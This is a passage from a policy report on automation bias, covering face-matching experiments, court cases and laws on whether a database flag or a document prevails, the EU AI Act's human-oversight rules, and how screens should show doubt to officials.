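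Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the pairs of strangers when the label was "same" and 17% when it was "different". They correctly accepted 72% of the same-person pairs when the label was "same" and 66% when it was "different". Overall accuracy barely changed: it was 73% with "same" labels, 75% with "different" labels and 75% for people who saw no labels. The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%).

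The labels moved the average answer by about 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale of certainty. Howard and colleagues' description of the shift as a full step applies only near the middle of the scale, where a label could change an answer from "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person".

The labels changed the volunteers' bias, which is how much likeness they required before answering "same". The labels did not measurably change sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell same-person pairs from pairs of strangers. Suppose a clerk scores the likeness of each pair from 1 to 10. She gives ten same-person pairs scores of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and ten pairs of strangers scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7. With no label, she answers "same" to any pair scoring 6 or more.

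| | Same-person pairs accepted | Pairs of strangers accepted | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Different" label: she requires a 7 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| No label: she requires a 6 | 7 | 2 | 15 |
| "Same" label: she requires a 5 | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| No label, but a better eye for faces | 8 | 1 | 17 |

In the first three rows, only her bias changes. When she accepts more true matches, she also accepts more false ones, and she is right 15 times whatever the label. In the last row, her sensitivity has improved, so she accepts more true matches and fewer false ones.

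Howard and colleagues' results resemble the first three rows. They measured sensitivity as the gap between how alike the two kinds of pair typically look, in standard deviations. Sensitivity was 1.39 without labels, 1.38 with the label "different" and 1.24 with the label "same", differences small enough to be due to chance. These results don't support other researchers' suggestion that labels distract people from the faces, because distraction should have reduced sensitivity.

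Telling people to ignore the labels may not help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed labels that researchers had told them to ignore.

A bias towards the label is useful if the label is usually right. If the clerk's software is right nine times in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated to how alike the faces look to her, her accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, although she is no better at comparing faces. That is still below the 90% she would get by always copying the software. On the pairs that the software gets wrong, her accuracy falls from 75% to 65%.

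### People with a system against the system alone

Carragher and Hancock found much the same pattern in five experiments with 608 people in Britain. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84. Most saw a line such as "Computer says: same" with the second set. The algorithm had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers added mistakes to its answers, in most experiments on the pairs that were hardest for the algorithm.

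| System's accuracy | People alone | The same people with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6%, with a similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9%, but people did not know this | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5%, with mistakes on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5%, with mistakes on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8%, but people did not know this | 76.0% | 75.0% |

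People improved with every good system but never did as well on average as the system alone. In the first experiment, they got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong. The system got only two wrong, so people made at least 12 of those mistakes by overruling a correct result, even though the researchers had told them exactly how accurate the system was. Neither seeing a similarity score nor knowing the system's accuracy made a significant difference.

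People also missed the system's mistakes. In the first experiment, a wrong label reduced accuracy by about 5 percentage points on same-person pairs and 15 on pairs of strangers, though this rests on only four pairs. Carragher and Hancock then made a system that erred only on easy pairs, which about nine in ten people or more had judged correctly without help. Accuracy on these pairs still fell when the label was wrong, and people did worse than the system, although the researchers had expected them to correct its mistakes and beat it.

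The system that was right only 54.8% of the time did no measurable harm, even when people weren't warned that it was inaccurate. They seem to have worked out roughly how much to rely on a system, but not which of its answers were wrong.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, gave 160 Americans a system that was right on 38 of 40 pairs, and average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. The 130 people who had said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 points, and the other 30 by about 6. But on the two pairs that the system got wrong, those who trusted it were right 53% of the time and the others 67%. Without the system's labels, both groups had been right about 78% of the time on similar pairs. The gap between the groups is weak evidence because each person saw only two wrong results. If it is real, an agency that measured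 only overall accuracy would see that trust improved results but not that it made people more likely to accept the system's errors.

Fifteen people got all 40 pairs right, including the two that the system got wrong. They were already fairly good at matching faces, averaging 86% without help. Another eight caught both mistakes but overruled two correct results, so they scored the same as the system. Most people expected to score lower than the system. They knew it was right 95% of the time, but on average they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help.

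### When nearly every pair is a match

Half of the pairs in those experiments showed two different people, whereas nearly every traveller at a passport gate is the passport's true holder. Mueller and colleagues used a more realistic mix of 160 pairs, of which only 16 were mismatched, and a system that classified every pair correctly. People first judged each pair without help, then saw the system's result and judged the pair again. One group saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. The other saw only "match" or "mismatch".

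Both groups improved by about the same amount. Nobody got every pair right, although anyone could have done so by copying the system. People who saw only labels quickly became more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more of the mismatched pairs. The labels also changed their confidence by about the same amount on every pair, including those on which the system was least certain. People who saw scores changed their confidence less when the score was near the threshold.

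Mueller and colleagues recommend that users always see the score. Their results give some support for this, but they recruited the two groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random. Their system also made no mistakes, so the experiments could not show whether a score helps people catch a wrong match.

A readiness to answer "match" harms different people depending on the job. At a passport gate, it lets an impostor through. A police officer whose alerts are nearly always right might develop the same habit, which would harm innocent people who resemble someone on a watchlist.

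### Does it matter how and when the result appears?

Two 2026 papers by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested whether people catch an algorithm's real face-matching mistakes. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* varied what people knew, what they saw on the screen and how many pairs were mismatched. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* varied when the algorithm's result appeared. Each of the six experiments had between 75 and 94 participants, and the algorithm was right on about 93% of pairs.

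| What the researchers changed | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the algorithm was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy: 95%, 70% or not given | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Share of mismatched pairs: 50%, 10% or 5% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| A similarity score added to the label | About 1 point higher | No improvement |
| Label only on request | No significant difference | No significant difference |
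| Score only on request | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Label only after the person had disagreed with it | No significant difference | Lower |

People did best on average when they had no figure for the algorithm's accuracy, but the differences among the three versions could easily be due to chance. The experiment on rare mismatches was too small to show that rarity is harmless. When 5% of pairs were mismatched, people saw only two mismatched pairs, and the algorithm was wrong about one of them. People were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare, as Mueller's volunteers had been.

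The similarity score helped only when the algorithm was right. It also made people more certain of their answers. Most of the algorithm's mistakes had scores close to the threshold, so people could have taken a score in that range as a reason to look again. Instead, they may have taken the score as extra support for the label beside it. Mueller's volunteers, who used the score to adjust their confidence, saw it without a label.

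When the algorithm was wrong, people's accuracy was 19% lower in one of these experiments and 29% lower in another. Kokje and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied on the algorithm too much. But the figures probably exaggerate the effect of its advice, because pairs that mislead software also tend to mislead people. A fairer test compares answers to the same pairs with and without the algorithm's label, and the experiments on timing allow that comparison.

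In the first of those, people could press a key to see the label, and did so for 27% of pairs. They were more likely to follow a label they had asked for than one that appeared automatically. When they didn't ask for the label, they avoided some wrong advice but also missed some good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In the second, the label was always visible and people could ask for the score. They asked for it on 12% of pairs when the label was right and 20% when it was wrong, so they may have sensed the error. But those who asked were not significantly better at rejecting wrong labels, and they rejected more correct ones. They probably asked because they already doubted the label, so it is hard to know whether seeing the score changed their decisions.

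In the last experiment, people first judged each pair of faces on their own and saw the algorithm's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answer. Their first answers were right about 88% of the time, a figure calculated from the published results, and their final answers were right 93.2% of the time. The algorithm alone was right 92.5% of the time, and people who saw its answer together with the faces were right 92.3% of the time. The 93.2% result is a rare case of people and software together doing better than the software alone, though by only 0.7 percentage points.

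The results are more encouraging for the 15% or so of pairs on which people disagreed with the algorithm. The algorithm was right on only 64% of these pairs. People changed their answer in 59% of the cases where it was right, but in only 16% of the cases where it was wrong. They could often tell, then, whether they or the algorithm had made the mistake, and this is the best evidence in these experiments that people can catch a wrong match.

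With this method, nothing on the screen prompted people to look again if their first answer matched the algorithm's mistake, which happened with about a quarter of the mistakes. People ended up agreeing with 38% of the algorithm's mistakes, compared with 28% when they saw its answer together with the faces. That 28% is barely higher than the 26% who made the same mistake before seeing any advice, so most of the errors that look like deference would probably have happened anyway. The algorithm was wrong on only nine pairs, so these percentages are imprecise.

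In another method, the person rates the pair of faces without seeing the algorithm's answer, and a computer then combines the two ratings. In an earlier study that Kokje and colleagues cite, combining one forensic examiner with an algorithm in this way produced perfect accuracy. Carragher and Hancock think the approach is promising but point out that people would still need a way to report an obvious mistake by the software.

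### Could inviting challenge make decisions worse?

These results raise an objection to asking officials to question a face match. If the software is right more often than the person, officials who question it may overturn correct results. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people who copied the system would have got 82 of 84 pairs right, while those who used their own judgement got about 70. An agency that urged its staff to trust their eyes could make more mistakes than one with no human check.

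The objection is sound for a task like the one in the experiments, but a system that is better than people on average may not be better on the cases that reach them. Suppose a passport gate fails to recognise 100 of 10,000 honest travellers and also stops five impostors. Officers who followed every flag would be right five times out of 105. If they judged the faces for themselves and were right 80% of the time, they would be right 84 times. The flagged travellers may be harder to match than most, for instance because their photographs are old, but even officers with 60% accuracy would be right 63 times.

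With watchlist alerts, a second look at the face may do more harm. At the invented venue described earlier, 18,000 of the 20,000 alerts over 1,000 days were correct. Suppose officers judge by the face alone and overrule half of the wrong alerts and 15% of the correct ones, about the rate in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment. Half is a generous assumption, because false alerts pick out people who look very much like someone on the list.

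| What officers do | Listed people released | Innocent people held | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every alert | 0 | 2,000 | 90% |
| Overrule alerts by looking at the face | 2,700 | 1,000 | 81.5% |
| Overrule only when the register confirms a licence in another name | 18 | 100 | 99.4% |

Looking at the face lowers accuracy, as the objection predicts, but an agency might still prefer it to following every alert because it halves the number of innocent people held. If holding an innocent person is ten times as bad as releasing a listed one, looking at the face is better than following every alert.

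The third row is much better than the first two, at least if confirmed licences in a second identity are as rare among listed people as the example assumes. The experiments could not show this advantage because participants saw only faces, while an official often has independent evidence. The results are therefore a good reason not to rely on a second look at the face, but they do little to justify discouraging staff from checking a document.

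Officials would still have to give the document its proper weight, which Officer Jager failed to do in Reno.

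## Does the law put the flag or the document first?

Legislators can decide in advance whether the document or the system record takes precedence. Most laws leave this to the official's judgment, but motor insurance law often doesn't. Britain and some American states have opposite rules for when a driver shows an insurance certificate at the roadside but the officer's check finds no policy for the car. In Britain, a genuine certificate that covers the journey takes precedence, while in Montana the electronic record usually does.

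### The order of the test in Pryor

British police can seize a car on the spot if they believe it is uninsured. The power comes from section 165A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, *Power to seize vehicles driven without licence or insurance*, which sets three conditions for a car that has stopped:

1. A uniformed officer requires the driver to produce evidence of insurance.
2. The driver fails to produce it.
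3. The officer has reasonable grounds for believing that the car is uninsured.

An officer who has seen a database flag is likely to start at the third condition. Something like this happened when two constables in Greater Manchester stopped a Mr Burton in a Honda belonging to his friend, Mr Pryor. According to Cooper, in *road traffic*, Burton handed over Pryor's written permission and a certificate from his own insurer, Saga. His policy covered him to drive other people's cars with the owner's consent. The constables phoned Saga, found no evidence of a policy for the Honda itself, and seized it. The case digest *Pryor v Greater Manchester Police* adds that they had also noticed the car was not yet registered to Pryor, who had only recently bought it. The car was later destroyed.

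Pryor sued the police and lost, but won in the Court of Appeal in 2011. Lord Justice Ward asked "what other certificate of insurance could he produce". Burton had produced the evidence the Act requires, so the second condition was not met and the constables had no power to seize the car, however reasonable their doubts were. Such a seizure can make the police liable for damages, according to the summary in Inner Temple Library's *Pryor v Chief Constable of the Greater Manchester Police* (2011).

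Saga's records were correct. Saga had no policy for the Honda because its policy covered Burton, and a search by car will miss cover that belongs to the driver. The constables would probably have got a more useful answer by asking whether Burton was insured to drive a friend's car.

The ruling does not require police to accept forgeries, because the Act defines a certificate as something an insurer has issued. An officer still has to judge whether the paper is genuine.

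### What counts as a valid certificate

North Wales Police later refused to accept a genuine insurance certificate because the driver seemed to have given the insurer false answers. In October 2019 they had seized a converted lorry from Astrid Linse, a German artist who had no proof of insurance with her. That December she obtained a certificate from the insurer NFU Mutual, and a sergeant confirmed that it was valid. Another officer then rang the insurer and concluded that Linse had not mentioned some driving convictions, a pending prosecution or the fact that she lived in the lorry. She said the convictions were her son's. The officer decided that the omissions had "invalidated" the policy and refused to release the lorry.

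In *Linse v North Wales Police* (2020), Judge Jarman ruled in the High Court that the officer was wrong. An insurer misled by a customer may cancel the policy as if it had never existed, but the policy remains in force until the insurer does so. NFU Mutual did cancel the policy the next year, as the officer had guessed it would, but the certificate was still valid in December.

The police sold the lorry for £6,260 in March 2020, although they knew that Linse had gone to court. The High Court valued the lorry at £25,000 in a second judgment, *Linse, R (On the Application Of) v North Wales Police* (2020). The total damages were £36,500, according to Scottish Legal News' *German artist whose vehicle was unlawfully auctioned by Welsh police awarded £36,500*.

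*Linse* was about the rules for recovering a seized vehicle, and *Pryor* was about the power to seize one. Together they suggest that police may check whether an insurer issued a certificate and what it covers, but may not question the insurer's decision to issue it.

A procedure published by Nottinghamshire Police fits awkwardly with *Linse*. Before releasing a car, staff ring the insurer and ask whether the policyholder has disclosed the seizure and the coming prosecution. After *Linse*, a "no" would not justify keeping the car unless the insurer then cancelled the policy.

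The same procedure warns officers that a valid policy may be missing from the national insurance database, because insurers have seven days to enter it and brokers have 28. But if police seize a car because an insurer entered the wrong details, the owner has to pay the charges and claim them back from the insurer. Insurance Times' *National database for motor insurance blamed for hundreds of wrongfully impounded vehicles* describes vehicles seized after insurers failed to update the database.

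### States where the electronic record outranks the card

Montana introduced electronic checks partly because of false documents. Claims Journal (2012) reported that officials estimated up to one in seven drivers had no current insurance, and that some avoided tickets by showing a falsified card. Under the Montana Legislature's *Law enforcement use of verification system* (2023), the electronic response "supersedes an insurance card", so an officer may charge a driver even if the driver shows a card. FindLaw's *Mississippi Code Title 63. Motor Vehicles and Traffic Regulations § 63-16-5* (2025) contains almost the same rule.

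Both states allow officers to charge the driver but don't require it, and both allow for gaps in the records. Montana's rule does not apply to commercial policies, self-insured fleets or new temporary cover that is not yet in the system. In Mississippi, an officer may let a driver off during the first 60 days after an insurer issues temporary proof. Neither state lets officers stop a car only because the system shows no insurance.

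The law can also put the system ahead of the document in court. In Montana, a driver charged with failing to carry or show proof of insurance avoids conviction if the system confirms that she was covered at the time. According to the text in FindLaw (2024), paper proof is enough only when the system is unavailable. A driver who left her card at home, and whose insurer never entered her policy, could therefore struggle to defeat this charge. She could presumably still use the policy to fight the separate charge of driving uninsured.

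Other states use the electronic record to protect drivers:

- Under the Idaho Legislature's *Online insurance verification system*, officers must check the system and may not issue a citation if it confirms cover. If they cite an insured driver by mistake, the court must dismiss the citation and keep it off her record.
- Texas officers must try the system before citing anyone, under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1187*. The citation must also record that they could not confirm cover, according to texas.public.law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 601.191*.
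- In Louisiana, officers may not penalise a driver for a missing document if they can confirm cover electronically, according to FindLaw's *Louisiana Revised Statutes Tit. 32, § 863.1.1*.

It makes sense to trust a record of a policy more than the absence of one. A record may be missing because of a delay or a typing error, or because the policy insures the driver rather than the vehicle. A record is less likely to show cover by mistake, although it might if the policy was cancelled recently.

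In Kentucky, county clerks may not register a car that the system does not list as insured unless the owner has proof of insurance issued within the past week, an exception that allows for delays in updating the system. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Comparing States' Laws on Online Vehicle Insurance Verification* (2025) covers this rule and the laws of 18 other states. Several states also give owners time to respond before they lose their registration, including 20 working days in South Carolina and two notices of 30 days each in Tennessee.

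### Stamps and electronic records at European borders

European border officers had both passport stamps and electronic records between October 2025 and April 2026, while countries phased in the Entry/Exit System. *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out which of the two officers had to follow.

| What the officer found | Which source counted |
|---|---|
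| A stamp but no relevant electronic data | The stamp |
| Electronic data but no stamp | The electronic data |
| A stamp that contradicted a file with the traveller's biometric data | The electronic data |
| A stamp that contradicted a file without biometric data | The officer decided case by case |
| Neither a stamp nor a file | The officer could presume that the traveller had broken the rules, unless she showed otherwise |

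Officers also had to disregard the automatic day count and the automatic list of overstayers. They could not decide against a traveller solely because the system had no record of an entry or exit. The regulation still treats the data that officers did record as "reliable and accurate", which is consistent with these rules because every recorded crossing could be correct while many others were missing.

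Michelle O'Gorman's dispute at Faro on 28 March 2026 fell within this period. If officials relied on the automatic count, they should not have. If the system had no record of an earlier exit, they should have accepted her exit stamp. But if an officer added up the stamps wrongly, a rule about which source to trust would not have helped.

The preference for files with biometric data is harder to justify. Fingerprints are strong evidence that the file belongs to the traveller, but they do not show that an officer entered the right date. A complete file may suggest that the officer followed the full procedure, which is some reason to trust it, but a clear stamp with a different date could still be right.

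Since April 2026 the ordinary rules have applied, so officers no longer stamp passports routinely and may use the automatic count. Under Article 12 of the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's main law on border checks, they may presume an overstay if a traveller's permitted stay has run out and the system shows no exit. During the phased start, a missing exit record could not by itself justify a decision against a traveller, but now it can unless she disproves the overstay.

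She can rebut the presumption "by any means", as long as her evidence is credible. The law gives transport tickets and proof of presence outside the area as examples. A boarding pass or a payslip for shifts worked in Manchester could be enough. If she succeeds, officers must correct the record. They have to consider her payslip, but the law leaves them to decide how much weight to give it.

After April, officers still had to check old stamps as well as the electronic record for another 180 days, because the period they were counting could reach back to the phased start. Until 2031, authorities must also allow for gaps in records from that time. The regulation let countries suspend collecting facial images and fingerprints for a few months after April when queues became excessive, but this did not permit them to let people leave with no record at all.

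### Green v San Francisco and the unchecked plate

American constitutional law has no such table for police stops. Officers need reasonable suspicion, based on all the circumstances, and courts decide afterwards whether they had it. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court considered how far an unverified number-plate alert counts towards reasonable suspicion.

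One night in 2009, a police camera misread one digit of the license plate on Denise Green's Lexus. The officers in the camera car had a suspect with them, so they radioed the number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that the misread number belonged to a stolen GMC truck. A sergeant who heard the radio traffic pulled up behind Green. He could have read her plate but didn't, and officers ordered her out at gunpoint and handcuffed her.

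The appeals court held that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself provide reasonable suspicion. The sergeant argued that he could rely on his colleagues, but the court said a jury might find this unreasonable, since he had not made sure that anyone had checked the plate. The lower court had ruled for the city and the officers, and the appeals court overturned that decision.

The ruling makes it risky for an officer to assume that another has done the check. It would not have helped Chrisanna Elser in Colorado, because the cameras had read her plate correctly.

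### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates how people oversee AI systems rather than ranking flags against documents. Article 14 of its AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, border control and public benefits. They must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their results, and disregard or reverse a result in any particular case. The design must also help those people remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

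Awareness alone may achieve little. In one face-matching experiment, people followed labels that researchers had told them to ignore. The effect of a power to override also depends on what happens to the officials who use it. Welfare officials in Telangana had that power, but they had to give written reasons for using it.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. There are two large gaps:

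- The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Those are among the uses in which a wrong match can do the most harm.
- It does not cover one-to-one checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as those at passport gates.

A second person also adds little if both people look only at the faces. At the invented venue described earlier, one officer's look at the face raised the odds that an alert was right from 9 to 1 to only about 10 to 1. A second officer's look would raise them to about 11 to 1 at best. Having the second person check a licence with the issuing office would help much more, but Article 14 does not require this.

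These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here, and until August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Since February 2025, a related rule has barred police from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the basis of a live face recognition match. This rule has the same weakness as other lead-only rules.

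Article 14 would probably not cover some of the flags in these cases. The Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The Entry/Exit System's day count is arithmetic under fixed rules, though it can cost a traveller a holiday as easily as a face match can.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

British data protection law requires safeguards when a significant decision about someone is solely automated, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines as having no "meaningful human involvement". The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These rules came into force in February 2026, and similar ones, with more exceptions, cover the police. The 2026 High Court ruling on London's face recognition cameras did not depend on this test.

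The Act says little about what makes human involvement meaningful, beyond requiring organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. That makes cases like HMRC's child benefit suspensions hard to judge. A member of staff made each suspension but had nothing to weigh against the match. If the new test had applied then, claimants could have argued that the staff member's involvement was not meaningful.

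Even if they had won that argument, most of the safeguards would have helped only after the money stopped. The test also identifies only decisions that a clerk rubber-stamped. If a clerk reads a payslip and wrongly dismisses it, the clerk's involvement is probably meaningful, so the claimant has to use ordinary appeals. American rules under which a prediction alone cannot end a patient's care have a similar limit.

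### What a ranking rule gains and loses

A fixed ranking is easier to enforce. Pryor had to show only that Burton had produced the certificate, not that the constables' doubts were unreasonable. Jason Killinger has had a harder case to make, because the officer who jailed him in Reno received qualified immunity for the arrest. A clear rule about what to do when state records confirm a licence would have weakened that defence. It might also have helped the officer, who could have released Killinger without fearing blame if the match turned out to be correct.

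The accuracy of a ranking depends on its exceptions. Suppose 1,000 drivers show an insurance card and 950 of them are insured. The database misses 19 of the insured drivers and correctly shows no cover for the 50 uninsured ones, so officers face 69 conflicts between card and database. Suppose also that 15 of the 19 missing policies are less than a month old, and that only five of the uninsured drivers have a card that recent.

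| Rule | Insured drivers cited | Uninsured drivers let go | Conflicts decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record always wins | 19 | 0 | 72% |
| The card always wins | 0 | 50 | 28% |
| The record wins unless the card is less than a month old | 4 | 5 | 87% |
| Officers use their judgment and are right 80% of the time | 4 | 10 | 80% |

With these invented figures, a rule with one well-chosen exception works better than fairly good judgment. But if the database missed 95 insured drivers instead of 19, always trusting the card would cause fewer mistakes than always trusting the record. A ranking of the two sources depends on estimates of how often each fails, and legislators may not revise it when those rates change. People also have more reason to forge a card if it always overrides the record.

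The consequences of an error matter as well as the error rate. In Montana, an officer who trusts the record over the card may issue a charge, which a court can dismiss. In Britain, the officer takes the car away, and Pryor never got his back. It is therefore reasonable for British police to need more evidence before they act, even if their database is no less accurate than Montana's.

A ranking can also be badly chosen. US immigration officers are reportedly allowed to ignore a birth certificate if a face match contradicts it, with no stated exception for a certificate that the issuing office confirms. This saves officers from having to weigh the two, but it harms any citizen whom the face-matching app mistakes for someone else.

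The hardest part of writing a rule that puts the document first is that the same document can disprove one flag and be irrelevant to another. A rule that a confirmed licence overrides a face match would have freed Killinger, whose licence had a different name from the one in the casino's record. But it would also free a shoplifter whom a shop knows only from a camera still, even though his genuine licence contradicts nothing in the shop's record. A rule for face matches would therefore have to apply only when the licence contradicts a name, date of birth or other detail already in the record.

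## How should a system show doubt and invite challenge?

No rule can list every document that might disprove a flag, so the official at the counter often has to judge whether a document is relevant. What her screen shows can make this easy or nearly impossible. If it shows only "not eligible", she can't tell what a letter would have to prove.

Researchers have tested only a few improvements to such screens, mostly on volunteers who had no documents to consider. The case for the other improvements comes from real incidents or from reasoning.

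### Three doubts instead of one warning

A flag can be wrong because the system has found the wrong person, the record is out of date or incomplete, or the rule does not apply. The screen should show each doubt on its own line, since each calls for different evidence. Take the man whose permission to stay appeared to have expired in March. His name, date of birth and permit number match the record, so there is little doubt about who he is, and the rule is clear. But nobody has updated the record since March, and his extension letter is evidence that it may be out of date. A clerk who could see this would ring the office that issued the letter instead of comparing his face with a photograph.

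Some systems reduce their findings to one signal. Chiusi (2026) reports in *Automated Discrimination*, written for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, that the Home Office uses or is testing software that marks possible sham marriages with a red or green light. If officials see only the colour, they can't tell whether a red light reflects the couple's circumstances or someone else's record.

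The argument for separate lines comes from individual cases. Bismillah Bee, in Hyderabad, needed a charity's help to find the registration number of the car whose record left her without a ration card. If the officials' screen had shown which record was behind the flag, they could have given her the number on the first day. It is still a guess that officials decide better with three lines than with one, and three lines take longer to read.

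For a face search, the line about identity could also show the next-best candidates. The legal checklist for recruitment software in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes whether a system provides several alternatives instead of a single prediction. If two people in the database score almost the same, an officer can see that likeness alone won't settle who is in front of him. This suggestion rests on reasoning alone, and it carries the risk that he will simply choose the better of two wrong candidates.

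### What to show instead of "100 percent match"

The officer who jailed Jason Killinger in Reno called the casino's face match a "100 percent match". A screen should instead give the precision the agency has measured for this use, preferably as a count, such as "312 of the last 400 alerts we followed up were right". Unlike a percentage, a count shows how much evidence there is, since 3 out of 4 and 300 out of 400 are both 75%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related recommendation that systems show a range instead of a single value.

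Many agencies have never checked whether their flags were right. These agencies should display the message "We do not know how often these alerts are right" on their screens. An officer may find the message unhelpful, but it is true, and it would have removed one of the reasons for jailing Killinger.

Experiments give this change modest support. In earlier research that Kokje and colleagues describe, people followed a face-matching system more when the researchers claimed a higher accuracy for it, though its real accuracy was unchanged, so an inflated figure can increase deference. But even an accurate figure doesn't show which flags are wrong, and in the face-matching tests people who knew the system's accuracy still missed many of its mistakes. A high figure could do harm if an officer took "97% right" as a reason to ignore a licence that the register had confirmed. The screen should therefore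 also show, where the agency has counted it, how often flags were right when the person produced a confirmed document.

Similarity scores are a poor way to show doubt. Kokje and colleagues showed participants the scores as percentages and told them that anything above 60% counted as a match. Without that explanation, an officer might well read "61%" as a 61% chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

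### Conflicting evidence and the check that would settle it

Agencies often hold evidence that contradicts their own flags, as HMRC did when its payroll records showed that parents it had listed as abroad were working in Britain. The screen should show such evidence beside the flag. This recommendation is based mainly on cases, but it is consistent with the Dutch school experiment, in which few people followed a score displayed beside an assessment that contradicted it.

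Explaining how the system reached its result does not reliably lead to better decisions. In Kokje and colleagues' review of research on such explanations, some studies reported better decisions, some no change, and some more reliance on wrong advice, perhaps because the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust the system more.

Explanations may also cause the opposite error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models checking compliance work, with the evidence against a wrong answer always visible. Long accounts of the procedure made some models confidently reject correct work, but did not make the models miss errors. The study is only a hint about how people behave, but it is a reason to measure both errors before adding explanations to a screen.

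A system that shows officials facts they can verify seems safer than one that gives them an argument. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document assessment tool that puts source excerpts and links to the relevant policy clause beside each AI result, so a reviewer can check a claim without redoing the whole assessment. A border officer has less time, but could still use a line such as "height on record 1.88 m, height on licence 1.70 m".

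The screen should also name the quickest check that would settle the conflict. To find it, the system should first discard checks that could not change the outcome, then choose the fastest of the rest. Scanning a face again takes seconds, but the same software may well find the same look-alike. A call to the office that issued a licence takes ten minutes but could reverse the decision.

The wording of the check matters too. The constables in Greater Manchester who seized a borrowed Honda might have let it go if a screen had shown a prompt to ask the insurer, "Is this driver insured to drive this car?" The five police cases described earlier can't show how often officers would follow such a prompt, but an agency could find out cheaply by adding one at half its desks.

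### Assessment before advice

People who see an answer first tend to judge what follows in relation to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Kokje and colleagues summarise research, including work by Park and colleagues in 2019 and Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, that explored showing the advice later so that people have a chance to engage with the task on their own before it can influence them.

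Kokje and colleagues concluded from their face-matching experiments that delaying advice can make people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on right advice. A first view can be hard to change. The child-welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, opened the risk score only after forming their own view, and they hardly ever changed their minds.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes an independent first judgement in a list of remedies that it calls "known". That is too confident, because the remedy exchanges one error for another. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff handle 1,000 flags, of which 900 are right:

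| | Right flags overridden | Wrong flags followed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see the flag first | 18 | 80 | 98 |
| Staff record their own view first | 54 | 60 | 114 |

Recording a view first leads to 16 more mistakes overall but harms 20 fewer innocent people. On these figures, it is worthwhile if wrongly following a flag is at least 1.8 times as bad as wrongly overriding one. Wrongly jailing someone for trespass is easily that much worse than wrongly releasing them, but this is probably not true for a murder suspect.

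The 2026 simulation *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* tested the order of steps in welfare decisions, using four language models in place of human reviewers. The models made 16,070 eligibility decisions. When they saw the algorithm's recommendation before forming a provisional view, the share of its errors they corrected in routine cases fell by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

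In what the paper calls the "optimisation trap", reviewers keep their formal authority but do less and less real review because of early advice, condensed information and a heavy workload. Better software could make this worse. The more accurate the algorithm was in routine cases, the more the models relied on it in unusual ones, but only when its advice came first. Changes in where the models directed their attention did not reliably improve decisions about applicants with gaps in their documents or income from gig work, whose papers most need a careful reading.

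The paper warns against treating these figures as estimates of what a benefits clerk would do. Language models may react to the order of information differently from people. The researchers also used equations to track attention and trust, so some results may follow from the equations they chose. The simulation is most useful as a plan for an experiment in which half the staff of a real office would see recommendations early and the other half would see them late.

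Documents create a further difficulty that the face-matching experiments did not have. A traveller doesn't usually produce a letter cancelling an entry ban until someone mentions the ban, so an officer can't assess the letter before she knows about the flag. The screen could first show a neutral question, such as "Does this traveller have anything that shows her right to enter?", and then show the record once the officer has noted the answer. This takes perhaps a minute. Delaying the record would be a bad idea if the alert concerned an armed man, and pointless if the official had no other evidence to assess, as with HMRC's temporary staff.

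### IPIC and the work of saying no

The British Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool is the best-documented example of a system that requires more work from staff who disagree with it. IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends what a caseworker might do next, in order of priority. The caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. *Automating the hostile environment*, published by the campaign group Privacy International after a year of requests for internal documents, reports that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

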